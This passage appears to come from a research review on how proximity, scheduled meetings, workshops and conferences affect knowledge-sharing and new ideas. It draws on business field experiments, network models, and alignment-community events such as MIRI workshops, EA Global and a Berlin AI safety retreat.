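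Two other findings favour learning as the explanation. Workers gained most when their partner was a high performer, and the meetings narrowed the gap between strong and weak sellers. Both would be expected if weaker sellers learned techniques from stronger ones. If the meetings had only raised morale, there would be less reason for the partner's skill to matter.

The rewards gave colleagues a motive to share what they knew, but added little once the meetings were in place. So the main obstacle seems to have been on the side of the person who needed help. Roche and colleagues, who draw on this experiment, use the term "initiation costs" for the awkwardness of asking, the trouble of finding a time, and the effort of working out whom to ask. A scheduled meeting removes most of these. Sandvik told Tulane University that managers may need to engineer such conversations.

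### A year of monthly meetings in Nanchang

Cai and Szeidl (2018), in *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, tested a much larger commitment. They recruited 2,820 young companies in Nanchang, China, nearly all run by their owners. They randomly assigned 1,500 to groups of about ten from the same area of the city and kept the other 1,320 as a comparison. Each group was to meet once a month for a year. Members usually took turns hosting, showed the others round their company and then spent hours discussing matters such as loans, hiring and suppliers. A typical meeting lasted half a day.

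By the end of the year, the meetings had raised sales in the groups by 8.1%. A year after the programme ended, the difference was 10.3%. Profits, employment and scores for management practices also rose. The sales that owners reported matched their accounts, which suggests they weren't exaggerating to please the organisers.

Cai and Szeidl then tested whether information moved through the groups. They told randomly chosen owners about a government grant for companies and about a savings product for the owners themselves. Having an informed owner in the group made the uninformed owners about 30 percentage points more likely to apply. News of the grant spread less well in groups with more direct competitors, while competition made no difference to how news of the savings product spread. Owners apparently kept quiet about an opportunity that could help a rival's business.

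They also arranged one-off meetings between members of different groups. By the end of the year, owners had received referrals from 2.2 more people in their regular group than in the one-off group, and had formed business partnerships with 1.2 more. They also trusted their regular partners more. Regular groups spent far more hours together, so the comparison cannot show whether twelve separate meetings are better than the same number of hours in one week. It does suggest that either would work better than a single introduction.

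In Nanchang, the differences in referrals and partnerships remained a year after the meetings stopped. The lasting rise in sales there may therefore come partly from better management, which an owner can keep without seeing the group again, and partly from clients and suppliers whom the owner still deals with. In the sales company, the lasting gains probably came mostly from technique.

Cai and Szeidl estimate that the meetings raised the average company's profit by about twice what they cost to organise and attend. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Networking to Improve Business Performance in China* reports that the provincial authorities later extended the programme to another 5,000 companies. However, the owners had all volunteered, and those who attended at least ten of the twelve meetings received an official certificate, which helps to explain the average attendance of 87%. Without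 such an inducement, attendance might dwindle by the third month.

### Neighbours and appointments compared

None of these studies compared sitting near a colleague with meeting one regularly. Their effects can't be ranked either, because they measured different outcomes, such as sales (a 15% rise) and joint publication (a 1.46-point rise). But the studies suggest that the two kinds of contact solve different problems.

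People who work near each other can talk with little effort. They can ask a question without first deciding whether it is worth half an hour of a colleague's time, and they can hear about things they would not have known to ask about. But most of these contacts come to nothing, and the benefit depends on staying close. After the Jussieu laboratories moved apart, their reading overlapped less and they produced fewer highly cited papers together, though they did not clearly stop collaborating.

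Arranged meetings take more time, at six working days a year for each owner in Nanchang, but they produce conversations that people avoid when left to themselves. The owners in each group already worked in the same part of the city, and the sales staff already worked for the same company, yet being near each other had not been enough. An organiser might also usefully bring together the dissimilar start-ups that seldom went to the same lunches.

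Shared buildings and scheduled meetings can also work together. The Friday lunch was a fixed event in a building where people already worked near each other, and a shared staircase at Jussieu made planned meetings easier to hold. An office shared by several alignment groups could add regular paired conversations with little extra effort, because the people are already there.

### From sales and business to research

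Sales suits this kind of experiment. Salespeople all do much the same job, so a random partner probably knows something useful. They can try a new technique the next morning, and the company records the revenue. Researchers have similar practical knowledge, such as how to run an experiment cheaply, which software to use or how to write a grant application. Structured conversations should spread it about as well as they spread sales techniques.

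The evidence that arranged meetings produce new ideas is weaker. The sales staff passed on methods that already worked for somebody, and the experiment did not show that they invented any. A randomly paired researcher is also more likely to get a partner whose methods are of no use, as the Harvard results suggest, so research meetings probably need more careful matching than sales meetings. Studies of research meetings also need a longer follow-up, because a 20-week study at Jussieu would have ended long before the first extra collaborations appeared.

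The Nanchang results apply best where researchers can gain something comparable from a group, such as introductions to possible collaborators, news of funding and frank advice about running a team. The choice of members also matters, because research groups that apply to the same few funders might keep quiet about money, as competing owners apparently did about the grant.

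## How contact affects new combinations of ideas

Sales staff can gain from a colleague's technique by copying it. Researchers copy useful methods too, but much of what they hope for from a meeting is recombination, a new idea made by joining existing ones. Contact can help recombination by bringing different ideas together, but people who are always in touch tend to adopt the same ideas and then have less to combine.

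### How researchers measure recombination

Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues based a well-known measure on the journals that a paper cites, in *Atypical combinations and scientific impact* (2013). For each pair of journals in a reference list, they counted how often papers cited the two together. They then compared that count with the counts they got by shuffling references among papers at random:

z = (observed count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of shuffled counts

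Suppose papers cite two journals together 40 times, while shuffling gives an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Then z is (40 − 100) / 20 = −3, so the pair counts as unusual.

A reference list shows which work authors cited, but they may not have combined ideas from all of it. A physics paper that mentions one psychology article in its introduction can score as highly as one that builds a theory on that article. The measure also misses combinations of ideas from a single journal or conference. Many machine learning papers appear at the same few large conferences, so a paper that joined two distant parts of alignment research could look ordinary.

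Disruption scores depend instead on what later researchers cite. If they cite a paper without the work it built on, they are treating it as a new starting point. If they cite both, they are treating it as an addition to earlier work. The score is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite only the references. With 30, 10 and 60 such papers, D is (30 − 10) / 100 = 0.2. Scores run from −1 to 1. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) gives 0.96 for Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA and −0.017 for the 2001 paper on the human genome. That score puts the genome paper in the bottom 6%. Fewer than three papers in ten score above zero, so roughly two-thirds must lie between −0.017 and zero, and small differences in citing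 habits can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

The disruption score, D, is also an imperfect measure of recombination. A paper that joins two theories so well that later authors also cite the original work on both will get a low score. Missing data can produce a high score, because if a database lacks a paper's references, no later paper can appear to cite them and D is 1.

### Teams in one city and teams spread over several

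Lin and colleagues used disruption scores to compare teams based in one city with teams spread over two or more. They analysed 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. Among papers, 28% of those by single-city teams scored above zero, compared with 22% of those by teams whose members were over 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the figures were 67% and 55% respectively.

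Much of this gap seems to come from other differences between the teams. Lin and colleagues adjusted for field, period, team size, career age, the mix of disciplines and how many collaborators the members shared, and they compared each author's remote papers with the same author's single-city papers. After these adjustments, 20.4% of papers from single-city teams were disruptive, compared with 19.5% from remote teams. For patents, the gap was 1.7 percentage points.

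Even a small shortfall is interesting, because remote teams had more to combine. They were more likely to span disciplines (35.6% against 28.9%) and to include people with few collaborators in common. Lin and colleagues argue that distance makes it hard to work on half-formed ideas. Their evidence comes from statements of who did what in 89,575 papers from four journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. The same scientists helped conceive the research in 63% of their single-city papers but 51% of their remote ones, while their share of the experimental work hardly changed.

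The difference was largest between senior and junior people. In remote teams, two authors with the same number of citations conceived the research together 33% of the time. The share fell to 23% when one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In single-city teams, the gap in citations made almost no difference.

Teams choose whether to be remote, so comparing the same author's remote and on-site papers removes differences between people but not between projects. A biologist might work out an idea with a colleague down the corridor and then recruit laboratories in four countries to test it on more patients. The later paper would probably be less disruptive, and most of its authors would report that they had not conceived the research, but distance would not have caused either result.

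The asbestos moves at Jussieu largely avoid this objection, and new neighbours there wrote more highly cited papers together. But this does not confirm the result on disruption, because distant teams in Lin and colleagues' data received more citations.

Organisers also can't use this comparison to judge the effect of a short meeting, because it classifies teams by the cities their members work in. Researchers at two universities in Pittsburgh count as a single-city team even if they never visit each other, while a team that spent a week together at a workshop counts as remote if its members then went home to different cities.

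### Journals that moved to new shelves

People can also come across ideas by chance without meeting anyone. Before journals went online, a researcher fetching one from a library shelf would also see the journals next to it. In *Serendipity in Science*, Nahm, Murciano-Goroff and colleagues (2023) used a change in shelving rules to study how these chance encounters affected research.

North American libraries generally shelved journals alphabetically by title, but filed a journal under an organisation's name if its title included one. New cataloguing rules, which the national libraries adopted in 1981, ended this exception. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* therefore moved from A to J, where a doctor looking for it might notice the *Journal of the American Mathematical Society*, shelved nearby because of its title rather than its subject.

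Nahm and colleagues followed 2.4 million publications by about 524,000 researchers at 115 universities. After a library moved a journal, people who used that journal became less likely to cite the journals beside its old place and more likely to cite those beside its new one. In the years after their library rearranged its journals, researchers were 1 to 5 percentage points more likely to cite a journal they had never cited before, from a baseline of 69%.

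On average, their papers became no more disruptive, but papers by researchers who had already been citing widely outside their main field did. Nahm and colleagues call these researchers "open". After the change, the most open researchers' chance of publishing a paper with a disruption score above zero rose by 3.3 percentage points relative to that of the least open. They also became more likely to write with new co-authors. Researchers who had published mostly in one field relied more on familiar journals, perhaps because the move had made other sources harder to find.

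The evidence on citations is stronger than the evidence on disruption. Nahm and colleagues could establish the year of the change for only 49 libraries and assumed 1981 for the other 66, so for most universities the "before" period is 1978 to 1980 and the "after" period runs to 1997. If widely read researchers became more disruptive in the 1980s for some other reason, the increase would look like an effect of the shelves. The results were similar when Nahm and colleagues used only libraries known to have switched in other years, which is some reassurance, but there were at most 18 of those.

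These results are slightly at odds with those from Confer, where unsought talks on distant subjects led to almost no citations. Alphabetical neighbours are usually distant in subject too. Repeated exposure may explain the difference, since a library user might pass the same shelf every week for years, while a conference talk happens only once.

### Why well-connected groups can settle too early

New combinations need a supply of different ideas, and there is a theoretical argument that too much contact uses it up. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, the philosopher Kevin Zollman starts with four medical researchers who each choose between an old treatment and a new one, using whichever seems better. They know how well the old treatment works, so only trials of the new one produce information.

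Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D, who try it, both get disappointing results. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes's rule, each result therefore multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4 / 0.6, or two-thirds. D starts with a belief of 0.66, which is odds of 0.66 / 0.34 = 1.94. After both results, the odds are 1.94 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.86, and D's belief is 0.86 / 1.86 = 0.46. The table gives each researcher's belief that the new treatment is better.

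| Researcher | At the start | Treatment tried | If everyone shares results | If nobody shares results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | old | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.49 | old | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| C | 0.51 | new | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | new | 0.46 | 0.56 |

If they share results, all four beliefs fall below 0.5. Everyone goes back to the old treatment, so the group gets no further evidence and never discovers its mistake. If they don't share, D keeps using the new treatment and may discover that the early results were bad luck. The chance of two misleading results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

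Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In some, everyone saw everyone's results, while in others the researchers formed a ring and saw only the results of the two people beside them. At every size he tried, the rings settled on the better treatment more often, but the fully connected groups settled faster. He also tested every possible network of three to six people and found the same trade-off. When only one member of a six-person group was still trying the new treatment, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to stop trying it by the next round.

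The imaginary researchers in this model choose between two methods and never combine them. The model still matters for recombination because people can only combine approaches that somebody has preserved.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, showed that the ring's advantage in Zollman's model depends on the success rates and the size of the group. Zollman had given the old method a success rate of 0.5 and the new one 0.501. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage was under 2 percentage points once the new method's rate reached 0.51, and it had vanished by 0.525. The ring also helped larger groups little. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, fully connected groups were right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while rings were right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

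Isolation therefore helps only when there are few researchers, each round brings little evidence, and the methods are almost equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, but it did in a related one where researchers often tried the method they thought worse. They conclude that cutting communication is a poor remedy even where the problem exists. It would be better to have some stubborn researchers keep testing an unpopular method, or to demand more data before anyone abandons it.

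Some areas of alignment research may meet these conditions. Little decisive evidence favors one approach over another, and only a handful of people may work on a particular question. If most of them share one of the field's few large offices, they could all hear about a discouraging result within hours.

Some evidence of the same problem comes from published science. *Social Connection Induces Cultural Contraction* describes research on claims about how drugs affect genes. When a few scientists had collaborated on several of the papers behind a claim, the papers drew on the same literature and methods, and the claim was much less likely to replicate. The scientists were not grouped at random, so weak claims may have attracted fewer independent teams in the first place.

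### Groups that work apart and then meet

Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested the effect of contact on a task that required recombination. They put 144 students into groups of six to play a computer game about curing a virus. Players started with six ingredients and mixed three at a time, and good mixtures unlocked better ingredients. Discoveries followed two separate paths, A and B. Players could follow either path alone for three steps, but the fourth step needed the third ingredient from both paths.

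In 12 of the groups, all players saw each other's mixtures after each of 72 turns. Each of the other 12 groups consisted of three pairs. For the first 36 turns, players saw only their partner's mixtures. After that, individual players briefly visited other pairs and then returned.

| Groups that discovered | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| third ingredient on path A | 50% | 91.7% |
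| third ingredient on path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that found both ingredients then combined them. If the two arrangements had been equally good, a split of seven groups to none would occur in only about one in 200 experiments. The fully connected groups did better early on because any good mixture spread at once. But this led everyone to follow the same path, and on average these groups had produced their best mixture by turn 35.

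Working apart did not guarantee variety. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs happened to take the same path. In the other two, the pairs started on different paths, but once they met, the pair that was behind switched to the other pair's path. Derex and Boyd also point out that learning was unusually easy in the game, since a click showed how to make any ingredient. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups lose skills and invent more slowly. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reviews later modelling that suggests an intermediate level of connection can be best, since groups with too few links never combine what they know.

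*How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) varied the timing of contact rather than the number of links. Groups of three tried to find the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, with 17 attempts of up to 50 seconds each. Members saw each other's latest routes on every attempt in some groups, on every third attempt in others, and never in the rest.

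| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Found the shortest route when the computer saved each person's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third attempt | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| None | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

Groups with constant contact tried the fewest routes and were the least likely to find the shortest. Groups with no contact found it fairly often, but their average route was worse because people with poor routes had nobody to learn from. Groups with occasional contact had average routes as good as those of groups with constant contact, and they found the shortest route at least as often as groups with no contact. Their advantage over constant contact in finding the shortest route was only narrowly statistically significant, and the experiment could not distinguish their success rate from that of groups with no contact.

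After working alone, the people who were already ahead improved when they saw the others' routes, even though those routes were worse than their own. A poor route can still contain a good stretch that the leader has missed, and fitting it into a better route is a small way of combining ideas. When contact was constant, the others' routes contained fewer such stretches.

The last column of the table gives a reason to be cautious about this result. When people could reload their best earlier route with a click, they explored less, and the differences between the three kinds of contact disappeared. People working alone can also get stuck on a single idea of their own.

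### When constant contact works better

Mason and Watts (2012) found the opposite in *Collaborative learning in networks*. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched for good solutions to a problem chosen to reward exploration. Groups did better in networks that spread information quickly than in those that spread it slowly.

Derex and Boyd attribute the disagreement to the structure of the problems. Players in the earlier experiment searched a map on which they could jump from any point to any other, so a group stuck on a mediocre solution could escape with one lucky guess. In the virus game, a group far along path A had no such escape, because the first steps on path B gave worse results than it already had. Some research resembles searching the map. Researchers choosing settings for training a model, for example, can try a distant value at any time. Building up a theory over several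 years is more like following a path, because a group that has taken one path can't easily try another.

The type of problem is a persuasive but incomplete explanation. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, randomly assigned people in a data science contest to networks that spread information faster or slower. In all 16 contests, people in the slower network found better statistical models. Participants adopted a new solution only if it was better than their current one, which makes it easy for a whole group to get stuck.

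According to *What Makes Groups Successful?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, fast networks do better than slow ones when members adopt the solution that most of the others propose, but worse when they copy the most successful member. Following the majority slows the early spread of a new solution, because several people have to adopt it before others follow, and this leaves time for alternatives.

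*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models copying separately from collaboration, in which people with different perspectives work out a solution that neither would have found alone. In its simulations, sparse networks do best when people mostly copy, and dense networks do best when people mostly collaborate. Groups in dense networks can get the benefits of both if they collaborate first and copy later. The experiments that favour partial contact did not test this kind of collaboration. Derex and Boyd forbade their players to talk, and Bernstein and colleagues showed theirs only each other's routes. In both experiments, "contact" meant seeing an anonymous stranger's answer.

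The experiments imitate reading preprints or following a shared results channel fairly well, but they are less like two researchers arguing at a whiteboard. They are therefore more reason to limit how often a group looks at everyone's latest results than to limit conversation. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, now holds that whether more connections make a group's beliefs more reliable depends on what the group is trying to learn.

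## Alignment workshops, conferences and unconferences

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent several years arranging for small groups of researchers to argue about one problem for a week. Experiments in which people see each other's answers don't capture this kind of exchange. Later alignment gatherings have been larger and have given more time to booked one-on-ones, participant-run sessions, or talks. Nobody chose attendees at random for these events, so most of the evidence concerns what followed a gathering rather than what the gathering caused.

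### MIRI's invited workshops

MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists 23 workshops between November 2012 and December 2016. The first brought four people together for a week and the second lasted three weeks, but from 2015 none ran for more than three days. Participants worked on open problems together, but MIRI chose the guests and the topic, so these were mostly arranged encounters.

The first workshop was about how an AI system could trust a modified version of itself. If a system changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is safe, it has to trust its successor's proofs before it can approve a successor that works the same way. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true. A related theorem by Alfred Tarski shows that a formal language able to describe arithmetic cannot define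 truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false".

Paul Christiano, who was at the University of California, Berkeley, arrived with the idea of using probability in place of truth. The system gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), including sentences about P itself, and it must satisfy this rule:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

If the probability of a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. Suppose G is the sentence "the probability of G is less than 0.3". If P(G) were 0.2, the system would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is below 0.3. That statement is G, so P(G) would have to be 1. If P(G) were 0.4, the system would assign probability 1 to G being false, so P(G) would have to be 0. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.3. The system can then assign probability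 1 to P(G) lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it never settles whether P(G) is below 0.3. It avoids the contradiction because it can represent its own probabilities to any precision short of exactness.

The proof shows that a consistent set of such probabilities exists, but not how to compute them. MIRI said that the approach might also help with Löb's theorem, but the group had not yet explored this.

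Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the four participants, recalled that they spent the week proving that version after version of Christiano's idea would not work. The version that looked promising came a day after the workshop was supposed to end. Although the timing was unplanned, this was not a chance encounter, since the same four people were still working on the same problem. This is a reason to leave some spare time at the end of a workshop, though it is only one case. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced the result four months later, with all four participants as authors.

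Online readers then provided some of the feedback that a larger workshop might have. One noticed that the main theorem was trivial as written, and Christiano corrected the statement, which was missing a symbol. Abram Demski, Gary Drescher and Jeremy Hahn also joined the discussion, and MIRI lists all three as participants in later workshops that year. MIRI may already have known them, so the discussion may not have led to their invitations.

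Thirteen people attended the December 2013 workshop, and MIRI published seven short reports from it. Each report has a single author, so a co-authorship map would show no collaboration. But MIRI says that several of the reports build on the July and November workshops and on research done between workshops. The main result in July, for example, concerned how a reasoner can become confident in a general mathematical statement by checking cases. Hahn wrote the December report on that subject, though he had not attended the July workshop. Three people attended both workshops and could have told him about the July work.

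Some of what happens at a workshop is never published. One participant in the April 2013 workshop began to hope that Christiano's method might offer a way around undecidability, the fact that no general procedure can answer certain questions about programs. Christiano quickly persuaded them that the hope was unfounded, which may have saved months of work.

The workshops may have mattered most for recruitment. According to MIRI's lists, six people who first attended from other institutions had joined its staff by the end of 2016, including Nate Soares, Scott Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor. MIRI presumably invited people it already thought promising, so some might have joined anyway.

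### Whether MIRI oversold its result

Jacob Steinhardt, a Stanford researcher who had attended the April workshop, thought that Christiano's result was interesting but that MIRI had oversold it. He argued that people predict their own behaviour without running into Löb's theorem, and that it was unclear why AI systems should be different. Computer scientists also routinely prove facts about particular programs, even though no method works for every program.

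Christiano agreed that MIRI had overstated the significance of his result, but replied that nobody yet had a formal account of reasoning such as "my decisions are good because my beliefs correspond to reality". He called his own work "plausibly but not obviously" a significant contribution. Another workshop participant objected to the comparison with programs, arguing that the difficulty lay in a system's trust in its own proofs rather than in programs that nobody can analyse.

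Steinhardt also pointed out that some of MIRI's other results concerned a form of decision theory that MIRI had invented and nobody else studied, which he said made it fairly easy to prove something new. This is a serious problem for judging workshops by their output, because a small invited group that sets its own problems can produce theorems at a good rate without learning whether anyone else needs them.

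### Booked one-on-ones at EA Global

Attendees at EA Global decide whom to meet. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs these conferences for people involved in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. AI safety is one of the movement's largest causes. According to *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), CEA had held 24 EA Global conferences since 2015. The conferences include talks and group meetups, but the organisers mainly encourage people to book one-on-ones through Swapcard, the app that FAR.AI used in London.

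*Supporting online connections*, by a member of CEA's staff, explains why people book so many meetings at conferences. They have set aside two days just to talk, so they ask for conversations they wouldn't normally think to request, and the people they ask are more willing to accept. The same people hardly use Swapcard between conferences. CEA's online team also built a map of community members open to contact, but it led to only about two messages a month. Being able to find people is evidently not enough to get them talking, as the sales company's experience also suggested.

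CEA defines a new connection as a person whom the attendee now feels comfortable asking for a favour. This can be somebody the attendee had met before but would not have asked. To get the total for a conference, CEA asks attendees for a number in a survey and calculates

total connections = number of attendees × average number reported

At EA Global London in October 2021, about 900 people attended in person and reported an average of 10.24 connections each, while 630 attended online and reported an average of 2.41. These figures imply about 10,700 connections in total.

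The total of 10,700 connections could represent as few as 5,350 pairs, because two people who each count the other add two connections. It may also be inflated if people who made more connections were more likely to answer the survey. In London, this bias was probably small, since 74% of those attending in person replied, and people who replied early reported no more connections than those who needed reminding. It could be larger where fewer people reply, as at the February 2024 Bay Area conference on global catastrophic risks such as AI, where only 184 of 820 attendees had replied when CEA published its results.

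The average number of new connections per attendee also changes little from one conference to another. It was 10 at a December 2025 conference in Amsterdam, according to Herbert, who led the organising team. That conference had 517 attendees and was part of EAGx, a series that local teams run with CEA's support. The Dutch event a year earlier had 380 attendees and the same average. A conference in Mexico City with 182 attendees averaged about 9.4. The number of new people someone can get to know in a weekend seems fairly constant, so the total number of connections depends mostly on attendance.

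### How many connections came from bookings

CEA has published the number of meetings that people arranged through Swapcard, which allows a rough estimate of how many connections came from booked meetings. CEA does not ask about this in its surveys, and staff have said that most connections came from booked one-on-ones or chance conversations, without separating the two. The table gives averages per person.

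| Conference | New connections | "Impactful" connections | Swapcard meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bay Area, 2023 | 11.5 | 4.8 | 5.26 |
| All three in 2023 | 9.72 | 4.09 | 5.24 |
| Bay Area, 2024 | 9.05 | 4.15 | 6.73 |

Even if every Swapcard meeting in 2024 had produced a new connection, about 2.3 connections per person (9.05 − 6.73) would still have come from somewhere else. For the 2023 Bay Area conference, the figure is about 6.2. Some of these connections would have come from meetings arranged by email, and others from meetups, where the organisers move people between tables. The rest presumably came from conversations at meals, in queues and in corridors.

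Between the two Bay Area conferences, booked meetings rose by 28% and new connections fell by 21%. More bookings therefore don't necessarily mean more connections, but two conferences with different themes aren't enough to show that bookings crowd out other contact.

### What becomes of the connections

*Supporting online connections* gives a best guess that 1–5% of EA Global connections lead to something concrete, such as a job or a joint paper. At an average of eight connections each, that is

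8 × 1% = 0.08 to 8 × 5% = 0.4 outcomes per attendee

or one outcome for every 2.5 to 12.5 people. The London conference of June 2025 had a net cost of about $850 per attendee, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). If the guess held there, each outcome would have cost CEA between about $2,100 and $10,600, not counting the attendees' own time. That could be excellent value for a good collaboration, but the guess comes from one member of staff and the range is wide.

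*EAGxCambridge 2023 retrospective* estimates that the event produced about 4,200 new connections and that attendees rated about 1,700 of them (40%) as potentially impactful. The organisers warn that people generally don't know how impactful a given connection is.

Another problem is that people may misremember how they made a connection. In a 2020 survey of the effective altruism community, 5.9% of respondents said they had found a valuable connection through its online forum, and 11.3% said so of EA Global. After following up with some of the forum users, CEA's staff thought the true figure for the forum was nearer 2%. *Supporting online connections* says a similar reduction for EA Global would be unsurprising.

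CEA runs follow-up surveys, usually about three months after a conference, and finds that many people no longer remember their conversations. But surveys at three months also miss results that take longer to appear. Angelina Li volunteered at EA Global in Boston in 2017, where an organiser wrote down her name as someone who had done well. Five years later, the organiser contacted her about a job, which she took.

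### Criticism of the connection count

One frequent attendee objected that CEA counted connections without regard to quality. If a conference admits twice as many junior people, they will make many connections with each other and the count will rise, even though senior people will have to sort through more requests to find a conversation worth having. The critic also suspected that many connections were "a bit fake", and suggested asking people later whether they had followed them up. CEA's staff largely agreed, and its later surveys also ask about connections that might help people have more impact. This is an improvement, but it still relies on attendees' predictions.

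Another attendee questioned the emphasis on one-on-ones. Booked meetings work best for people who already know what they want and who might have it, but this attendee was returning to community building after several years away and wanted to know what others in the field thought needed doing. The attendee couldn't tell whom to ask by searching Swapcard by category, and found open-ended one-on-ones draining. A group conversation would have worked better, but at the meetups a bell rang every ten to fifteen minutes for everyone to change tables, just as conversations were getting going.

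Counting connections also leaves out learning. For *How do attendees get value from EA community-building events?*, CEA's staff sorted survey answers into categories such as making connections, learning about careers and finding motivation. Combined, the categories that involved learning ranked above connections, even though the survey had asked about connections explicitly. The analysis is rough, but it fits the evidence from computer science that people can learn from a talk without getting to know anyone.

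*Case control survey of EAGx attendees* comes closest to providing a comparison group, with data on people who went to an EAGx conference and people who did not. It found no lasting effect after six months on outcomes such as donations and the number of connections in the community. CEA replied that the survey was very likely too small to detect an effect. Its staff also think most of the value comes from a few attendees whose plans change a great deal, which a comparison of averages could easily miss.

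That reply is reasonable. Suppose that 5% of attendees and 1% of other people make a major career change. A survey would need about 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The comparison group was also flawed, because only about 5% of non-attendees replied. Those who did were probably unusually committed and would have stayed involved without a conference. The result is weak evidence against large effects on the typical attendee and provides little evidence about rare ones.

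CEA's more recent figures mostly concern size and satisfaction. The London conference of June 2025 had 1,596 attendees, the most at any EA Global up to then. The 523 survey respondents rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.07 out of 10 on average. *A reflection on EA Global London* says that more than 10,000 meetings probably took place, but does not count connections. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, count 2,943 different people at EA Global conferences in 2025, up 28% on 2024. They also use LinkedIn to count past participants in CEA's programmes who now hold high-impact jobs, but say this does not show what the programmes caused.

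Solar expected over 1,000 people in San Francisco in February 2026 and the largest EA Global yet in London that May (*David Solar's quick takes*). MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group that attended in London, reports meeting people from the AI forecasting group Epoch, the World Bank and the UK's AI safety institute, but does not say which of these meetings were booked in advance.

### An empty timetable in Berlin

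At an unconference, the participants set the programme. In 2023, 67 people who worked on AI safety, or intended to, met in Berlin for the three-day AI Safety Europe Retreat. Wache, one of its two organisers, says the organisers put up an empty timetable and let participants add talks, discussions and workshops wherever they liked. Several sessions ran at once, usually with 10 to 20 people in each.

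The organisers did reserve several slots for one-on-ones, and they encouraged people to put these ahead of sessions. Many participants said afterwards that the one-on-ones were the most valuable part. The organisers also told people they could leave any session or conversation that was not a good use of their time. People who leave early probably miss some of the accidental learning that Confer's records captured.

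An unconference involves less chance than its name suggests. The organisers don't know in advance what the sessions will be, but each participant still picks one from a timetable. For the participant, the session is as much a planned meeting as a talk at an ordinary conference. The difference is in who gets to speak. Wache thinks that people defer less when nobody is labelled a "speaker", and that this makes it easier to disagree or admit confusion. One reader worried that the format gives up control over quality. Wache replied that one of her most useful sessions came from a non-expert who had not prepared a polished talk. She found it useful because the group was small enough for her to ask a lot of questions.

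Participants reported an average of 6.7 new connections. The question was narrower than CEA's, since it counted only people working on AI safety whom the participant would ask for a roughly half-hour favour, such as comments on a draft. Although the average was lower than CEA's, participants made new connections with a larger share of the others there, about one in ten compared with about one in ninety at EA Global in the Bay Area in 2024.

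Wache surveyed the participants again four months later, and 36 replied. The table shows some of their answers. The last column counts everyone who didn't reply as having nothing to report, so it gives the lowest possible share.

| Reported after four months | People | Share of replies | Share of all 67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made useful connections | 26 | 72% | 39% |
| Got a better picture of the field | 13 | 36% | 19% |
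| Began a research collaboration with someone from the retreat | 7 | 19% | 10% |
| Changed or reconsidered which area to work in | 7 | 19% | 10% |
| Applied to the training programme MATS because of the retreat | 5 | 14% | 7% |

Some of the seven people may have been working with each other, so there could have been as few as four collaborations. Seven is 1.6% of the retreat's total of about 449 connections (67 × 6.7), which is within the range the CEA staff member guessed for EA Global. Both figures are too rough for the agreement to mean much, but together they suggest that an organiser should expect a few collaborations from several hundred new connections.

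At the end of the retreat, nine people said they would start a project because of it. Wache expected about five to do so, but more than nine people had started one by the follow-up. She left out anything people said they would have done anyway. She also notes that they answered in free text and that her categories are subjective. There was no comparison group.

Self-reports can also understate the benefits of an event. Three people wrote that the retreat had not changed much for them but that they thought they had helped others. Other participants had named all three as particularly helpful. A survey covering only what people gained would give these three low scores and leave out the help they gave others.

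The survey did not ask how the collaborators had met. Wache writes that free time lets people talk to someone without needing a reason, which booked meetings don't do well. At a retreat, people can walk over, see how the conversation goes and leave. She adds that most new connections make little difference but a few make a great deal, so even somebody who knows 200 people in the field can gain from meeting ten more.

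### ILIAD and its proceedings

ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, began as a mixture of conference and unconference. *Announcing ILIAD* promised sessions that participants would propose and lead, along with organised tracks for people who found that much freedom intimidating. The tracks included agent foundations and singular learning theory, which uses geometry and statistics to study how neural networks learn. About 120 people came to Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, in August and September 2024.

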